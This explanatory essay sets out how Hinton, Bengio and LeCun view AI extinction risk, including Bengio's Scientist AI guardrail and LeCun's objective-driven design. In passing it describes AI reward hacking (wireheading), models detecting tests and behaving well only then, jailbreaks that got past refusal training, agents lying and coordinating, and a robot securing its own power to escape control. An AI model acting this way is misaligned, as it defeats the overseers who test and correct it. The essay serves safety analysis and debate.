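At first Hinton didn't want to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. When CBS asked him for one in March 2023, he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). When Lazarus pushed him two months later, he said 50%. He reasoned, loosely crediting Pascal, that if you have two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, you should give them equal odds.

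Hinton's 50% was a way of saying that he had no idea. Giving every possibility equal odds is a poor way to estimate a risk, because the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If the alternatives are "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", the chance of extinction is 50%. If you split the second into "AI takes over but keeps us alive" and "people stay in charge", it drops to 33%, though you have learned nothing.

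Hinton's usual estimate of the existential risk, 10% to 20%, partly reflects other people's opinions. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he gave the lower figure to take into account the opinions of everyone he knew. He has also described himself as slightly depressive and said he allows for that. Bengio made a similar comment to the Associated Press in May 2023, calling Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself more of an optimist (O'Brien).

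It is reasonable to move towards the views of people who know as much as you do. If one person says 50% and three equally well-informed colleagues say 1%, the average is about 13%, which is in Hinton's usual range. But anyone who averages his public number with LeCun's near-zero estimate may be counting the sceptics twice, because Hinton has already adjusted his number towards their views.

Hinton's figures don't all describe the same event. TechSpot quotes him giving 10% to 20%, "just a wild guess", for AI taking over rather than for AI wiping out humanity. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of his talks, gives a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years. Hinton seems to use one rough number for both takeover and extinction by takeover, though takeover should be more likely because AI could take over without killing everyone.

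A much lower figure appeared in October 2026, in the headline of an El País interview. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quotes him as saying that he is not a doomer and thinks there is "a 1% chance it will destroy us". That is hard to reconcile with the bus comparison he had given the Guardian eight days earlier. About four weeks later he told Kennedy there was a "significant chance" of extermination, the same words he had used to Lazarus in 2023. He may have had a narrower event in mind, or the newspaper may have got the number wrong, so one headline isn't enough to show that he has become so much more optimistic.

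### Washington and the 2026 interviews

On 16 September 2026 Hinton briefed US senators at the Capitol in a closed session led by Bernie Sanders, and told reporters afterwards that Congress had perhaps a year (KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026)). He later told the Atlantic that the senators had responded well when he compared AI regulation to the approval of medicines. By then OpenAI and SpaceX had backed a call from Anthropic, a rival AI company, to slow development of the most advanced models. Hinton thought this was better than nothing but not good enough, according to Ma.

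In the Guardian interview, published on 13 October, Hinton called AIs "alien beings". He had made the same comparison in 2023, telling Lazarus that the aliens had already landed and we hadn't noticed because their English was so good. By the Guardian interview, he had new evidence to point to. He said that rogue agents that learn to talk to each other were dismissed as science fiction a few years ago, "and it's all happened" (Constantin).

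His interviews in November were gloomier about politics. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reports his fear that governments will regulate AI properly only after a serious incident, such as an AI shutting down financial systems or causing large power failures. He also worried that a growing gap between rich and poor would tear society apart. The title comes from his remark that we might have been better off never developing AI. In 2023 he had defended his decision to work on it, given what he knew then. The later remark doesn't contradict that defence, because he was now judging how things had turned out.

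He seems to have shifted more on whether anyone can slow AI down. In 2023 he told Lazarus there was no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, because China would carry on if the West stopped. In his Channel 4 News interview in November 2026, he was unconvinced by Anthropic's use of much the same reasoning to justify pressing ahead. He asked whether it was better to join a relatively careful company and hope it got there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway" (Kennedy). He had already suggested in 2023 that countries might cooperate because an AI takeover would be bad for all of them.

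### Margaret Mitchell on present harms

The week Hinton's departure became public, Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, criticised him for staying silent while he had power there. Google had pushed out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020, after she studied the harms of large language models, and then forced out Mitchell too. Mitchell said that AI was already spreading discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women, and that it was a privilege to be able to skip over those harms "to worry about something farther off".

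When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru that week, he said her concerns were different from his and less serious than machines taking over. This explains his priorities but not his silence in 2020. He couldn't have warned Google's staff in 2020 about a danger he took seriously only from 2023, but he could have supported a colleague. His remark about self-censorship somewhat supports Mitchell's case, since he admits that working for a company affects what people say.

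The broader charge that Hinton ignores present harms is less fair. He was worried about autonomous weapons and political misuse of AI long before he worried about extinction, and in 2024 he talked to Thompson about cybercrime, fake election videos and lost jobs. But these aren't the harms Mitchell listed, and Hinton has spent much more time on what criminals and dictators might do with AI than on how ordinary products treat people.

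### Jensen Huang and the radiologists

Jensen Huang said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026 that "all of his predictions have been wrong," Constantin reports. The most famous example is from 2016, when Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within about five years deep learning would interpret medical scans better than they could. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists, and following his advice would have made a shortage of them worse.

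In his 2024 interview with Thompson, Hinton admitted he had been wrong to expect AI to be much better than clinicians at reading scans by 2021 (Digital Watch). He had overestimated short-term progress, and medicine had been slow to adopt new tools. He said that in 2024 AI was comparable with quite good experts on many kinds of scan, and would need another five to ten years to become clearly better. That puts his revised forecast between 2029 and 2034, so it is too early to call it wrong.

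Changing the date doesn't make the advice sound. Radiologists also choose which scans to order, talk to patients and other doctors, and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so a program can read images better than they do without replacing them. Hinton drew a conclusion about the whole profession from a prediction about one skill. His argument about extinction has a similar gap between what a machine can do and what will happen in a world full of people, rules and other machines.

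But Huang's "all" is wrong. Hinton bet his career on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and Nvidia became enormously valuable by selling the chips they run on. Hinton has also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2015 he expected no AI before 2070, which he now thinks was far too slow. So his record is a reason to distrust his dates, but it doesn't show that he always exaggerates.

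Hinton replied to Huang that he was only pointing to a serious risk. That is a fair defence of his 10% to 20% estimate, but it also makes the estimate nearly impossible to test, because humanity's survival wouldn't prove either a 10% or a 1% estimate wrong. Hinton himself has called the number a wild guess, so he and Huang disagree less than they seem to about how scientific it is. They disagree about what to do with a guess when, as Hinton put it, "you don't get a second chance". Even Huang told Klein that labs shouldn't release AI systems they don't have under control.

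## Why did Yoshua Bengio turn to safety research, and what is he building?

Bengio turned to safety research in the first half of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced him that superhuman AI might be only five to 20 years away. Through LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, he is trying to build Scientist AI, a powerful AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own. LawZero has published a detailed design and a mathematical safety argument, and the Canadian and German governments have promised it up to C$300 million, but the full system doesn't exist yet.

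### The winter of 2022 to 2023

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Less than four months later, Bengio signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He later explained in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had expected superhuman AI to take between 20 and 100 years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten that estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 95% confidence.

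Bengio was surprised by how much LLMs had improved simply by getting bigger. He thought they had mastered quick, intuitive answers but were still poor at slow, deliberate reasoning. Several research groups were working on that, though, and he thought minor changes in method might close the gap within a few years. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, so this part of his forecast has held up well.

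Hinton also gave a range of five to 20 years that spring, but his estimate isn't independent support for Bengio's. Bengio's FAQ refers readers to Hinton's argument about copies of an AI system that share what they learn, and in the post he published just before the FAQ, Bengio thanks Hinton for comments on a draft.

His shorter timeline explains much of his change in behaviour. Leaving the safety problem to younger people is reasonable if you expect superhuman AI around 2080, but not if you think it might arrive in 2028. Bengio (2026) is harsher about his earlier calm, which he attributed to motivated reasoning in an October 2026 letter to researchers he had trained.

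### The rogue AI argument

On 22 May 2023, Bengio (2023), in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, set out his case as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims. He calls an AI potentially rogue if it acts autonomously and could do catastrophic harm to a large share of humanity. His reasoning comes down to this:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence.
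2. A computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet.
3. Developers already know how to train AI systems to pursue goals.
4. A superintelligent AI that pursues goals is potentially rogue unless those goals guarantee that it will avoid harming humanity.
5. Nobody knows how to give an AI goals with that guarantee.
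6. So once people know how to build a superintelligence, somebody could build a potentially rogue one.

The fourth premise is close to true by definition, because an AI "could" do anything that its goals don't rule out. The conclusion is also modest, since, as Bengio points out, it doesn't mean that anyone will build such an AI or that the AI would do harm. The argument gives a reason to take the danger seriously but doesn't show how big the danger is.

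Bengio tries to fill that gap by describing how a rogue AI might come about. The quickest way is for someone to build one on purpose. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a lot of money, but anyone can download software and give it instructions in plain English. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse bad requests, but within months people found ways around the training. Bengio had been worrying about malicious use since at least 2017.

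An AI might also turn rogue without anyone wanting it to. Bengio compares AI systems to companies. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm, but that is hard to write down, so it tells them to make a profit within the law. Companies find loopholes, and the more powerful ones lobby to change the law. Similarly, an AI might gain control of its own reward, and its main goal might then be to stop people from taking the reward away. Researchers call gaining control of the reward "wireheading", after experiments in which animals with an electrode in the brain pressed a lever for pleasure until they starved.

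Competition could make matters worse, since companies and armies that give their AI more autonomy may beat those that don't. Bengio also worries about researchers who simply like the idea of making an artificial person with a survival instinct.

Bengio suggested that a ban on giving autonomy to any AI more capable than GPT-4 would be "a good start". Today's ordinary commercial agents would violate that ban. He also wanted to reduce the number of people who might want to destroy humanity by ending war and extreme poverty and giving everyone mental health care. These are good goals, but he also argued that one such person would be enough, so reducing the number would not remove the danger.

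He also wrote in the post that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. His later research grew out of this idea.

### Putting numbers on it

The FAQ came next, with questions from an imagined sceptic and answers from someone who is worried. It opens with a poll that breaks the risk into four probabilities, all of them assuming that society and its laws don't change much:

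- A: within ten years, a midsize company will be able to afford to build a superhuman AI.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will give one instructions that leave it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us anyway.

The overall risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

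The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose someone answers 50%, 80%, 50% and 80%. The middle part is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 9%. Someone who answers 20%, 50%, 20% and 95% gets 0.6%. Two people can use the method to find which step they disagree about, though it won't settle their argument.

Bengio adds that letting a thousand times fewer people use such an AI would cut the risk by almost as much. That is roughly right if everyone has the same small, independent chance of causing a disaster. The 9% would then fall to about 0.02%. But governments and large companies would keep access, and they have more resources and stronger motives to take risks than the average user. Bengio partly recognises this, since he wants the most powerful AI to be developed by international organisations that don't serve any one company or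 country.

He also answers LeCun's old proposal that we defend ourselves with other AIs. Bengio agrees that this could work, but says we would probably need a safe AI first. He has since spent much of his time trying to design one.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 governments held the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England, and commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio became the report's chair. About a hundred experts work on the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence and deliberately recommends no policies. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

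The 2026 edition reported that AI models had become better at detecting when they were being tested. Tests are much less useful if a model behaves well only during them, which strengthens the case for an AI whose design gives some assurance of safety before testing.

The report's contributors disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and as chair, Bengio has to represent the ones who think he is wrong. The report therefore isn't a statement of his own views. He makes his own proposals in his research papers.

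### An AI that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world to escape human control. Removing any one of these would remove most of the danger. A brilliant person who is completely paralysed, for example, can't do much harm. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could act only by stating probabilities.

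In their definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning. A program that learns to give accurate probabilities that a photo shows a cat or a dog has no preference between them, but it acquires one if its makers penalize mistakes about cats twice as heavily. They argue that today's LLMs acquire goals in two ways. The models learn from human writing, which reflects human drives, and developers then reward them for answers that people like.

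The design has two main parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, in the form of statements about what causes what. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates how likely the answer is given those theories. Neither part picks a favourite theory. Each theory gets a weight, which depends on how well it predicts the data and how simple it is:

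weight = probability of the data if the theory is true × prior probability of the theory

A theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. So if two theories fit the data equally well and one is three bits longer, the shorter one gets eight times the weight. If there are no other candidates, their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9, so the longer theory still counts. Statisticians call these probabilities the Bayesian posterior.

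Scientist AI would also keep what people say separate from what is true. Suppose a thousand web pages claim that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. An ordinary LLM learns that people often write this sentence. Scientist AI would record that each page made the claim and consider possible explanations, such as that the claim is true or that people enjoy repeating a good story. It could then predict that people will keep making the claim while giving it a very low probability of being true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this way of labelling the data epistemic contextualisation. It matters for safety because an AI that only reports what a writer said is less likely to adopt the writer's aims.

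### What GFlowNets do

Scientist AI can't list and weigh every possible explanation of the data, so it needs a way to find the good ones. Bengio hopes to do this with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which he and his colleagues introduced in 2021. The first uses of GFlowNets included proposing varied molecules that might work as drugs.

A GFlowNet builds something piece by piece, such as a molecule from groups of atoms or an explanation from statements. You can picture this as water running from one source through branching pipes, where each branch is a choice of the next piece and each outlet is a finished explanation. Training adjusts the flows until the same amount of water enters and leaves every junction, and the amount reaching each outlet equals that explanation's score. Picking branches in proportion to their flow then produces each explanation with a probability proportional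 to its score.

Suppose three explanations score 6, 3 and 1. A fully trained GFlowNet would produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A system trained only to get the highest score would tend to produce the first one every time, so you might never see the other two.

For Scientist AI, the score is the weight described above. The weight of a single explanation can be fairly easy to calculate, but turning it into a probability means dividing it by the total weight of all possible explanations, which is infeasible to calculate directly. A GFlowNet doesn't need that total in advance, because it learns it during training as the flow at the source. If its training error reached zero, its probabilities would be exactly right.

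No real network reaches that point. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that researchers had used these methods only for fairly short theories in narrow fields, with networks far smaller than the leading AI models. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer suggests statements that might bear on a question, so that the system can judge how likely each one is and average over them.

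### How it would block an agent

Bengio wants scientists to use Scientist AI directly, to suggest theories and choose informative experiments. For existential risk, its more important use is as a guardrail on other companies' agents. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will do harm, and ordinary software blocks it if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch.

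In an invented case of that kind, an agent asks to install a patch on a hospital's computers, and two explanations fit everything known about the patch. The first, with a probability of 0.9, is that it only fixes a fault. The second, with a probability of 0.1, is that it also lets attackers in. The hospital doesn't allow any action with more than a 0.01 chance of serious harm.

| Explanation | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Contribution |
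|---|---|---|---|
| It only fixes a fault | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It also lets attackers in | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | | | **0.0309** |

The average is about 0.031, three times the limit, so the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that used only the more likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.001 and allow the patch. The less likely explanation accounts for nearly all of the estimated risk, and the guardrail would block the patch even if that explanation had a probability of only 0.04.

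If the numbers are right, about 97 out of every 100 patches like this one would do no serious harm, so in most cases this caution only delays a repair at the hospital. Scientist AI also can't determine how much risk is worth taking, so people have to choose the limit.

The 2026 version makes a sensible change by comparing the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. If the hospital's computers are likely to fail anyway, the guardrail shouldn't count that risk against the patch.

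The same averaging works for unclear instructions. If a safety rule has several plausible meanings and an action is dangerous under one of them, the guardrail can block the action without determining which meaning was intended. This is quite a good answer to the problem of Russell's coffee machine, which caused harm because its makers had left something out of its objective. But it only works if the correct meaning is among those the guardrail checks.

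### The safety proof

An AI that predicts the world might still learn to manipulate it. A forecaster rewarded for being right could announce that a bank was about to collapse, and depositors would then cause the collapse by withdrawing their money. Bengio's main defence is to keep training from ever rewarding this. The 2026 paper proposes consequence-invariant training, in which every adjustment must depend only on a fixed set of data and the starting assumptions. What happens after someone uses a prediction can't affect that training run, and developers can't choose between versions of the model by how well they did in the outside world.

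The rule would be hard to follow perfectly over many years. The paper lets developers add later observations to the next model's data as ordinary evidence. Developers will presumably also abandon designs that customers find useless, which is a weak way of selecting models by their effects.

Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

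All possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the limit would be one in a million.

They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind need many coordinated mistakes. If a plot needed 30 separate false reports that an action is safe, and each independently had a one-in-two chance, all 30 would happen about one time in a billion. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards the plot.

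The multiplication is easy to accept, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The paper gives reasons to think they are, but no measurements from a large trained model. The mistakes also might not be independent, since one false belief about a certain kind of computer code could lead a predictor to wrongly approve a hundred actions.

The paper acknowledges that its proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse the predictor, inputs designed to fool it, or several predictors working together. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented LawZero's safety case as support for an AI that watches, judges and blocks the models companies already use. But a proof that the monitoring AI is unlikely to act against its users doesn't show how much harmful behavior it would catch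 in other models.

### What LawZero has, and who pays for it

Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, after Mila had helped to set it up. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero had raised US$30 million by its launch and more than US$35 million after the Gates grant. LawZero (2025) announced the grant in August and said it would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the launch funding at $40 million, which is probably the same money in Canadian dollars.

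Government funding came later. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. On 16 September, the two countries announced funding for it. LawZero (2026) gives the amount as "up to" C$300 million, so it may receive less than the $300 million that many headlines reported. The full amount would be roughly six times what LawZero had raised by the previous August. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin, hire more researchers and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

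LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that neither the market nor governments can put pressure on it. Two governments are now on course to be its largest backers by far, and Canada's AI minister has praised it for building AI "on Canadian terms". LawZero will find it harder to ignore these governments than it did a year ago, though their backing doesn't mean that either will interfere.

Its technical progress is harder to measure than its funding. The work began with two parallel plans, in case dangerous AI arrived before the ideal design was ready. The short-term plan was to turn an existing LLM into a guardrail by training it to produce short explanations along with its risk estimates. Mila researchers had already used GFlowNets to generate varied attacks on language models, and Bengio and his colleagues planned to reuse that method. The long-term plan was to train a Scientist AI from scratch,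 so that it wouldn't inherit human drives from an ordinary LLM.

By July 2026 the long-term plan had precise requirements and the safety proof. Bengio and colleagues list what data labelling must achieve, but say they don't yet have a complete algorithm for this important step. Sorting what people say from what is true, across something like the whole internet, is one of the hardest parts of the project. In November, Be Giant was still describing Scientist AI as under construction.

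### Turning a predictor into an agent

The most obvious objection is that anyone with a good enough predictor can make an agent out of it. You ask the predictor what a clever agent would do next to reach some goal, do it, add the result to the predictor's input, and ask again. A short program could run this loop. The whole system would then behave as if it had a goal, even though the predictor has none.

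Bengio and his co-authors raise this problem themselves. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold answers that are too likely to lead to harm. They add that technical measures aren't enough without laws and treaties. That seems right, because someone who steals the model can remove the second copy. So Scientist AI offers much better protection against accidents than against the malicious person who worried Bengio most in 2023.

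Bengio doesn't want to rule out such agents forever. The 2025 paper suggests that turning a Scientist AI into an agent, with its guardrails in place, might be a good starting point for safer agents. It also says that humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. That defense resembles LeCun's plan of setting one AI against another, but Bengio wants a trustworthy AI to help work out whether such an agent can be safe before anyone builds it.

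A predictor might also develop hidden goals during training without anyone noticing. Bengio and his colleagues reply that a hidden plan takes extra information to describe, and ten extra bits make a theory about a thousand times less likely. A hidden plan would also use computing power that the model needs for accurate predictions. They can also have the AI answer as if nobody will see its answer, which removes the point of manipulating anyone. But they admit that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that they haven't fully solved this problem.

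### Why companies might not want it

Agents can do work that people will pay for, and a system that only estimates probabilities is less useful to most customers. The 2025 paper quotes an estimate by Russell that human-level AI would be worth around ten quadrillion dollars. Companies won't give up a share of that to adopt Bengio's safer design.

Bengio and his co-authors agree that competition pushes companies towards agents, and they see global coordination as the only real solution. They hope countries will find it easier to coordinate if they can get many of the benefits of AI without the most dangerous kind. They propose the guardrail in case coordination fails, because companies could keep selling agents and add the guardrail to them. Companies did keep building agents, and by September 2026 Bengio had written *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, about how some of them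 had misbehaved.

Adding a guardrail would be expensive. The 2025 paper says the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way round it. If LawZero has to match the best models of companies with far more money and computing power, C$300 million isn't much. LawZero might do better to persuade those companies, or their governments, to build the guardrails themselves.

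### When the averaging goes wrong

Averaging over two explanations is easy, but a real question may have more explanations than any computer could list. Bengio and his colleagues use the example of wet grass. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but to estimate how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, you also have to consider snow, sprinklers and everything else that might have wet it.

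They reply that most of the computation can be done in advance. A neural network trains on a huge number of examples generated by the world model and learns to estimate the average quickly. More computing power should make its estimates more accurate, so a bigger Scientist AI should be safer. If so, this would reverse the trend they see in today's models, which they say become more prone to deception with size.

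But a network can miss an important explanation altogether. They compare the search to someone with very poor eyesight trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. However many peaks this person has climbed, there may be another elsewhere. In the hospital example, a system that missed the second explanation would put the risk at 0.001 and approve the patch.

They suggest giving the AI every theory scientists have already proposed, and using a stricter limit when it is unsure of its own estimate. Both would help, though neither is much use against a danger no one has thought of. More computing power brings the estimates closer to what the data support, but the 2026 paper accepts that the data may not contain enough information to recognise every hazard.

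## Why does Yann LeCun reject the extinction argument?

LeCun expects people to build superhuman machines gradually, notice faults along the way and design the machines to obey. His best-known claim about AI is that today's LLMs can't become such machines, but his rejection of the extinction argument depends more on his belief that he knows roughly how to build an AI that people can control.

LeCun rejects the extinction argument for four reasons. He thinks LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence, and that progress will be gradual enough for people to see trouble coming. He also argues that an intelligent machine won't want to dominate anyone unless somebody builds that wish into it, and that engineers can make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by improving the design over many years.

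You can accept some of these claims and reject others. If LLMs are a dead end, superhuman AI may take longer to arrive, but the delay wouldn't make it safe. LeCun has never said that it won't arrive. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says he has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

### What LeCun thinks LLMs are missing

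On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun named four abilities he considers essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, long-term memory, reasoning, and planning. He said that LLMs have none of these, or have them only in a very primitive form. He thinks a large part of the problem is that they learn from text.

He likes to compare an LLM with a four-year-old. At the time, a large LLM learned from about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that makes 20 trillion bytes, and a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with roughly 20 million bytes a second travelling from the eyes to the brain:

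16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1,150,000,000,000,000 bytes

So the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data. LeCun was still using this comparison at a Paris conference in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though. What a child sees usually changes very little from one second to the next, while a page of a physics textbook may hold the results of a century's work. When Fridman made a similar objection, LeCun replied that people don't bother to write down what everyone already knows, so much of what babies learn by watching never gets into text.

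*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment that fits this view. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make detours, which suggests that it had learned to imitate directions without learning a reliable map. A general LLM learns from far more than taxi directions, so the experiment doesn't show that every LLM must fail this way.

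LeCun also argued in 2024 that an LLM spends the same amount of computing power on every token, so a hard question gets no more thought than an easy one if the answers are equally long. This is true, but an LLM can get more thinking time by writing more tokens before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did six months later. LeCun had expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of LLMs. But o1 was an LLM that still wrote one token at a time, and OpenAI had mainly changed how it trained the model.

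### Do errors pile up?

LeCun has a mathematical argument as well. An LLM picks a token, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to pick the next one. Each pick has some chance of taking the answer outside the range of reasonable ones. To keep things simple, suppose that chance is *e* for every word, whatever came before. The chance that an answer of *n* words contains no error is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

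| Length of answer | Error-free if 1 word in 100 goes wrong | Error-free if 1 word in 10,000 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 words | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 words | practically 0% | 37% |

A lower error rate only delays the problem, because a long enough answer will still almost certainly go wrong. If this is true of LLMs, they can't be trusted with long pieces of work.

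The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun told Fridman was "a very strong assumption". For example, an LLM could get one word in five wrong in 5% of its answers and make no errors in the rest. It would still get one word in 100 wrong on average, but 95% of its answers would be entirely correct, however long they were.

An LLM's errors can also be corrected. The LLM can reread a wrong step and replace it, or another program can catch the mistake. Suppose a reliable check follows every 100 words and the LLM rewrites any stretch that fails. If one word in 100 is wrong, each stretch takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the LLM writes about 2,700 words to produce 1,000 correct ones. If the only check came at the end, it would have to write the whole 1,000-word answer about 23,000 times on average.

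The strength of LeCun's argument depends largely on whether answers can be checked reliably. Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, and software can verify every step of a formal proof. LeCun makes the same point to Manyika, and says that judging other kinds of answer more often takes a human. His argument is therefore weak for code and mathematics, but stronger for something like a business plan, where an early mistake may go unnoticed until the money is spent.

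LeCun's better argument doesn't need the formula. He told Fridman that developers can train an LLM to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest form a "long tail" too large to cover. People had already made LLMs produce nonsense by adding a random string of characters to a question or translating a few of its words into another language.

### Predicting without the details

LeCun described his alternative in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). It is built around a world model.

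The obvious way to train a world model is to show it videos and make it predict the next frames. LeCun and his colleagues at Meta tried this for about ten years, and he told Fridman that their attempts to learn by predicting pixels had been "a complete failure". An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame. If a camera moves across a room, you can predict that a wall will come into view, but not the pattern on the carpet.

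LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It is easiest to follow with a video clip:

1. Make a copy of the clip with parts of it hidden.
2. Run both versions through encoders, which are neural networks that turn each version into a list of numbers called a representation.
3. Have another network, the predictor, use the representation of the damaged version to guess the representation of the full one.
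4. Adjust the networks to make the guess closer.

The system never has to redraw the hidden parts, so the encoder can leave out the carpet. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

An encoder can also produce the same numbers for every clip, in which case the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, training must also push the encoder to keep as much information about the clip as it can while still leaving out what nobody could predict.

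LeCun wants to stack several such models. The lower ones would predict the next moment in detail, and the higher ones would predict further ahead in less detail. People seem to do something similar, since you can plan a trip from New York to Paris without deciding how to move your legs on the way to the taxi.

### Planning with guardrails

A world model only predicts, so LeCun adds other parts to turn it into an agent. In slides for a July talk, LeCun (2023) lists six modules of a design he calls objective-driven AI. Perception estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts what will happen next, and a cost module calculates how bad each predicted state would be. An actor then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the rest for each task.

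The cost can include guardrails. Suppose a warehouse robot delivering a pallet has a cost equal to the time in seconds plus 10,000 times the predicted chance of hitting someone. The direct route takes 20 seconds with a 5% chance of hitting a worker, so its cost is 20 + 500 = 520. A longer route takes 35 seconds with a 0.01% chance, so its cost is 35 + 1 = 36, and the robot chooses it.

LeCun thinks an objective-driven machine would be easier to control than an LLM. Developers train an LLM to refuse dangerous requests and hope that it will also refuse new ones. An objective-driven machine scores each plan against its objectives and guardrails before acting, so the guardrails still apply in situations that nobody trained it for. He suggests one guardrail that makes the machine obey humans and another that makes it disobey if obeying would hurt other humans. Lex Fridman noticed that these resemble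 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In many of Asimov's stories, the laws have results that nobody intended, and LeCun agreed that his guardrails would too.

Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun said in an April lecture that almost none of the agents companies sell today can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) quotes him calling LLMs "completely helpless" in the physical world. So he wants to replace the kind of AI that alarms Hinton and Bengio, not defend it.

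### Who decides what counts as a cost?

Suppose the longer route in the warehouse ends with the pallet blocking a fire exit. If nobody thought of fire exits, the route's cost is still 36 and the robot still takes it. Russell raised this problem in 2019. Putting guardrails in the cost function doesn't remove it, because people still have to write the guardrails.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, develops this objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He focuses on the intrinsic cost, a fixed part of LeCun's design that works rather like innate human drives. LeCun's suggestions for it include pain, hunger, curiosity, and pleasure in human company. Byrnes argues that the first three would give a machine reasons to escape control. For example, a robot that dislikes having a low battery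 and suspects that people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply.

The friendlier drives are hard to code. Byrnes imagines engineers paying people to rate video frames for human joy and for praise of the robot, then training a network on the ratings and building it into the machine as a fixed part. The machine might then score highest by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thank it. Ordinary mistakes in the ratings matter more than usual because the machine searches for the plan with the lowest cost, and a plan can have a very low cost simply because the network has misjudged it.

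Byrnes had to guess how LeCun meant these drives to work, since the paper describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes doesn't say the problem is unsolvable, and he works on it full time. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to him, proposes changes to the design that might help. But Byrnes thinks developers should stop other work on such a machine until they solve the problem, whereas LeCun would work out the safeguards as he goes.

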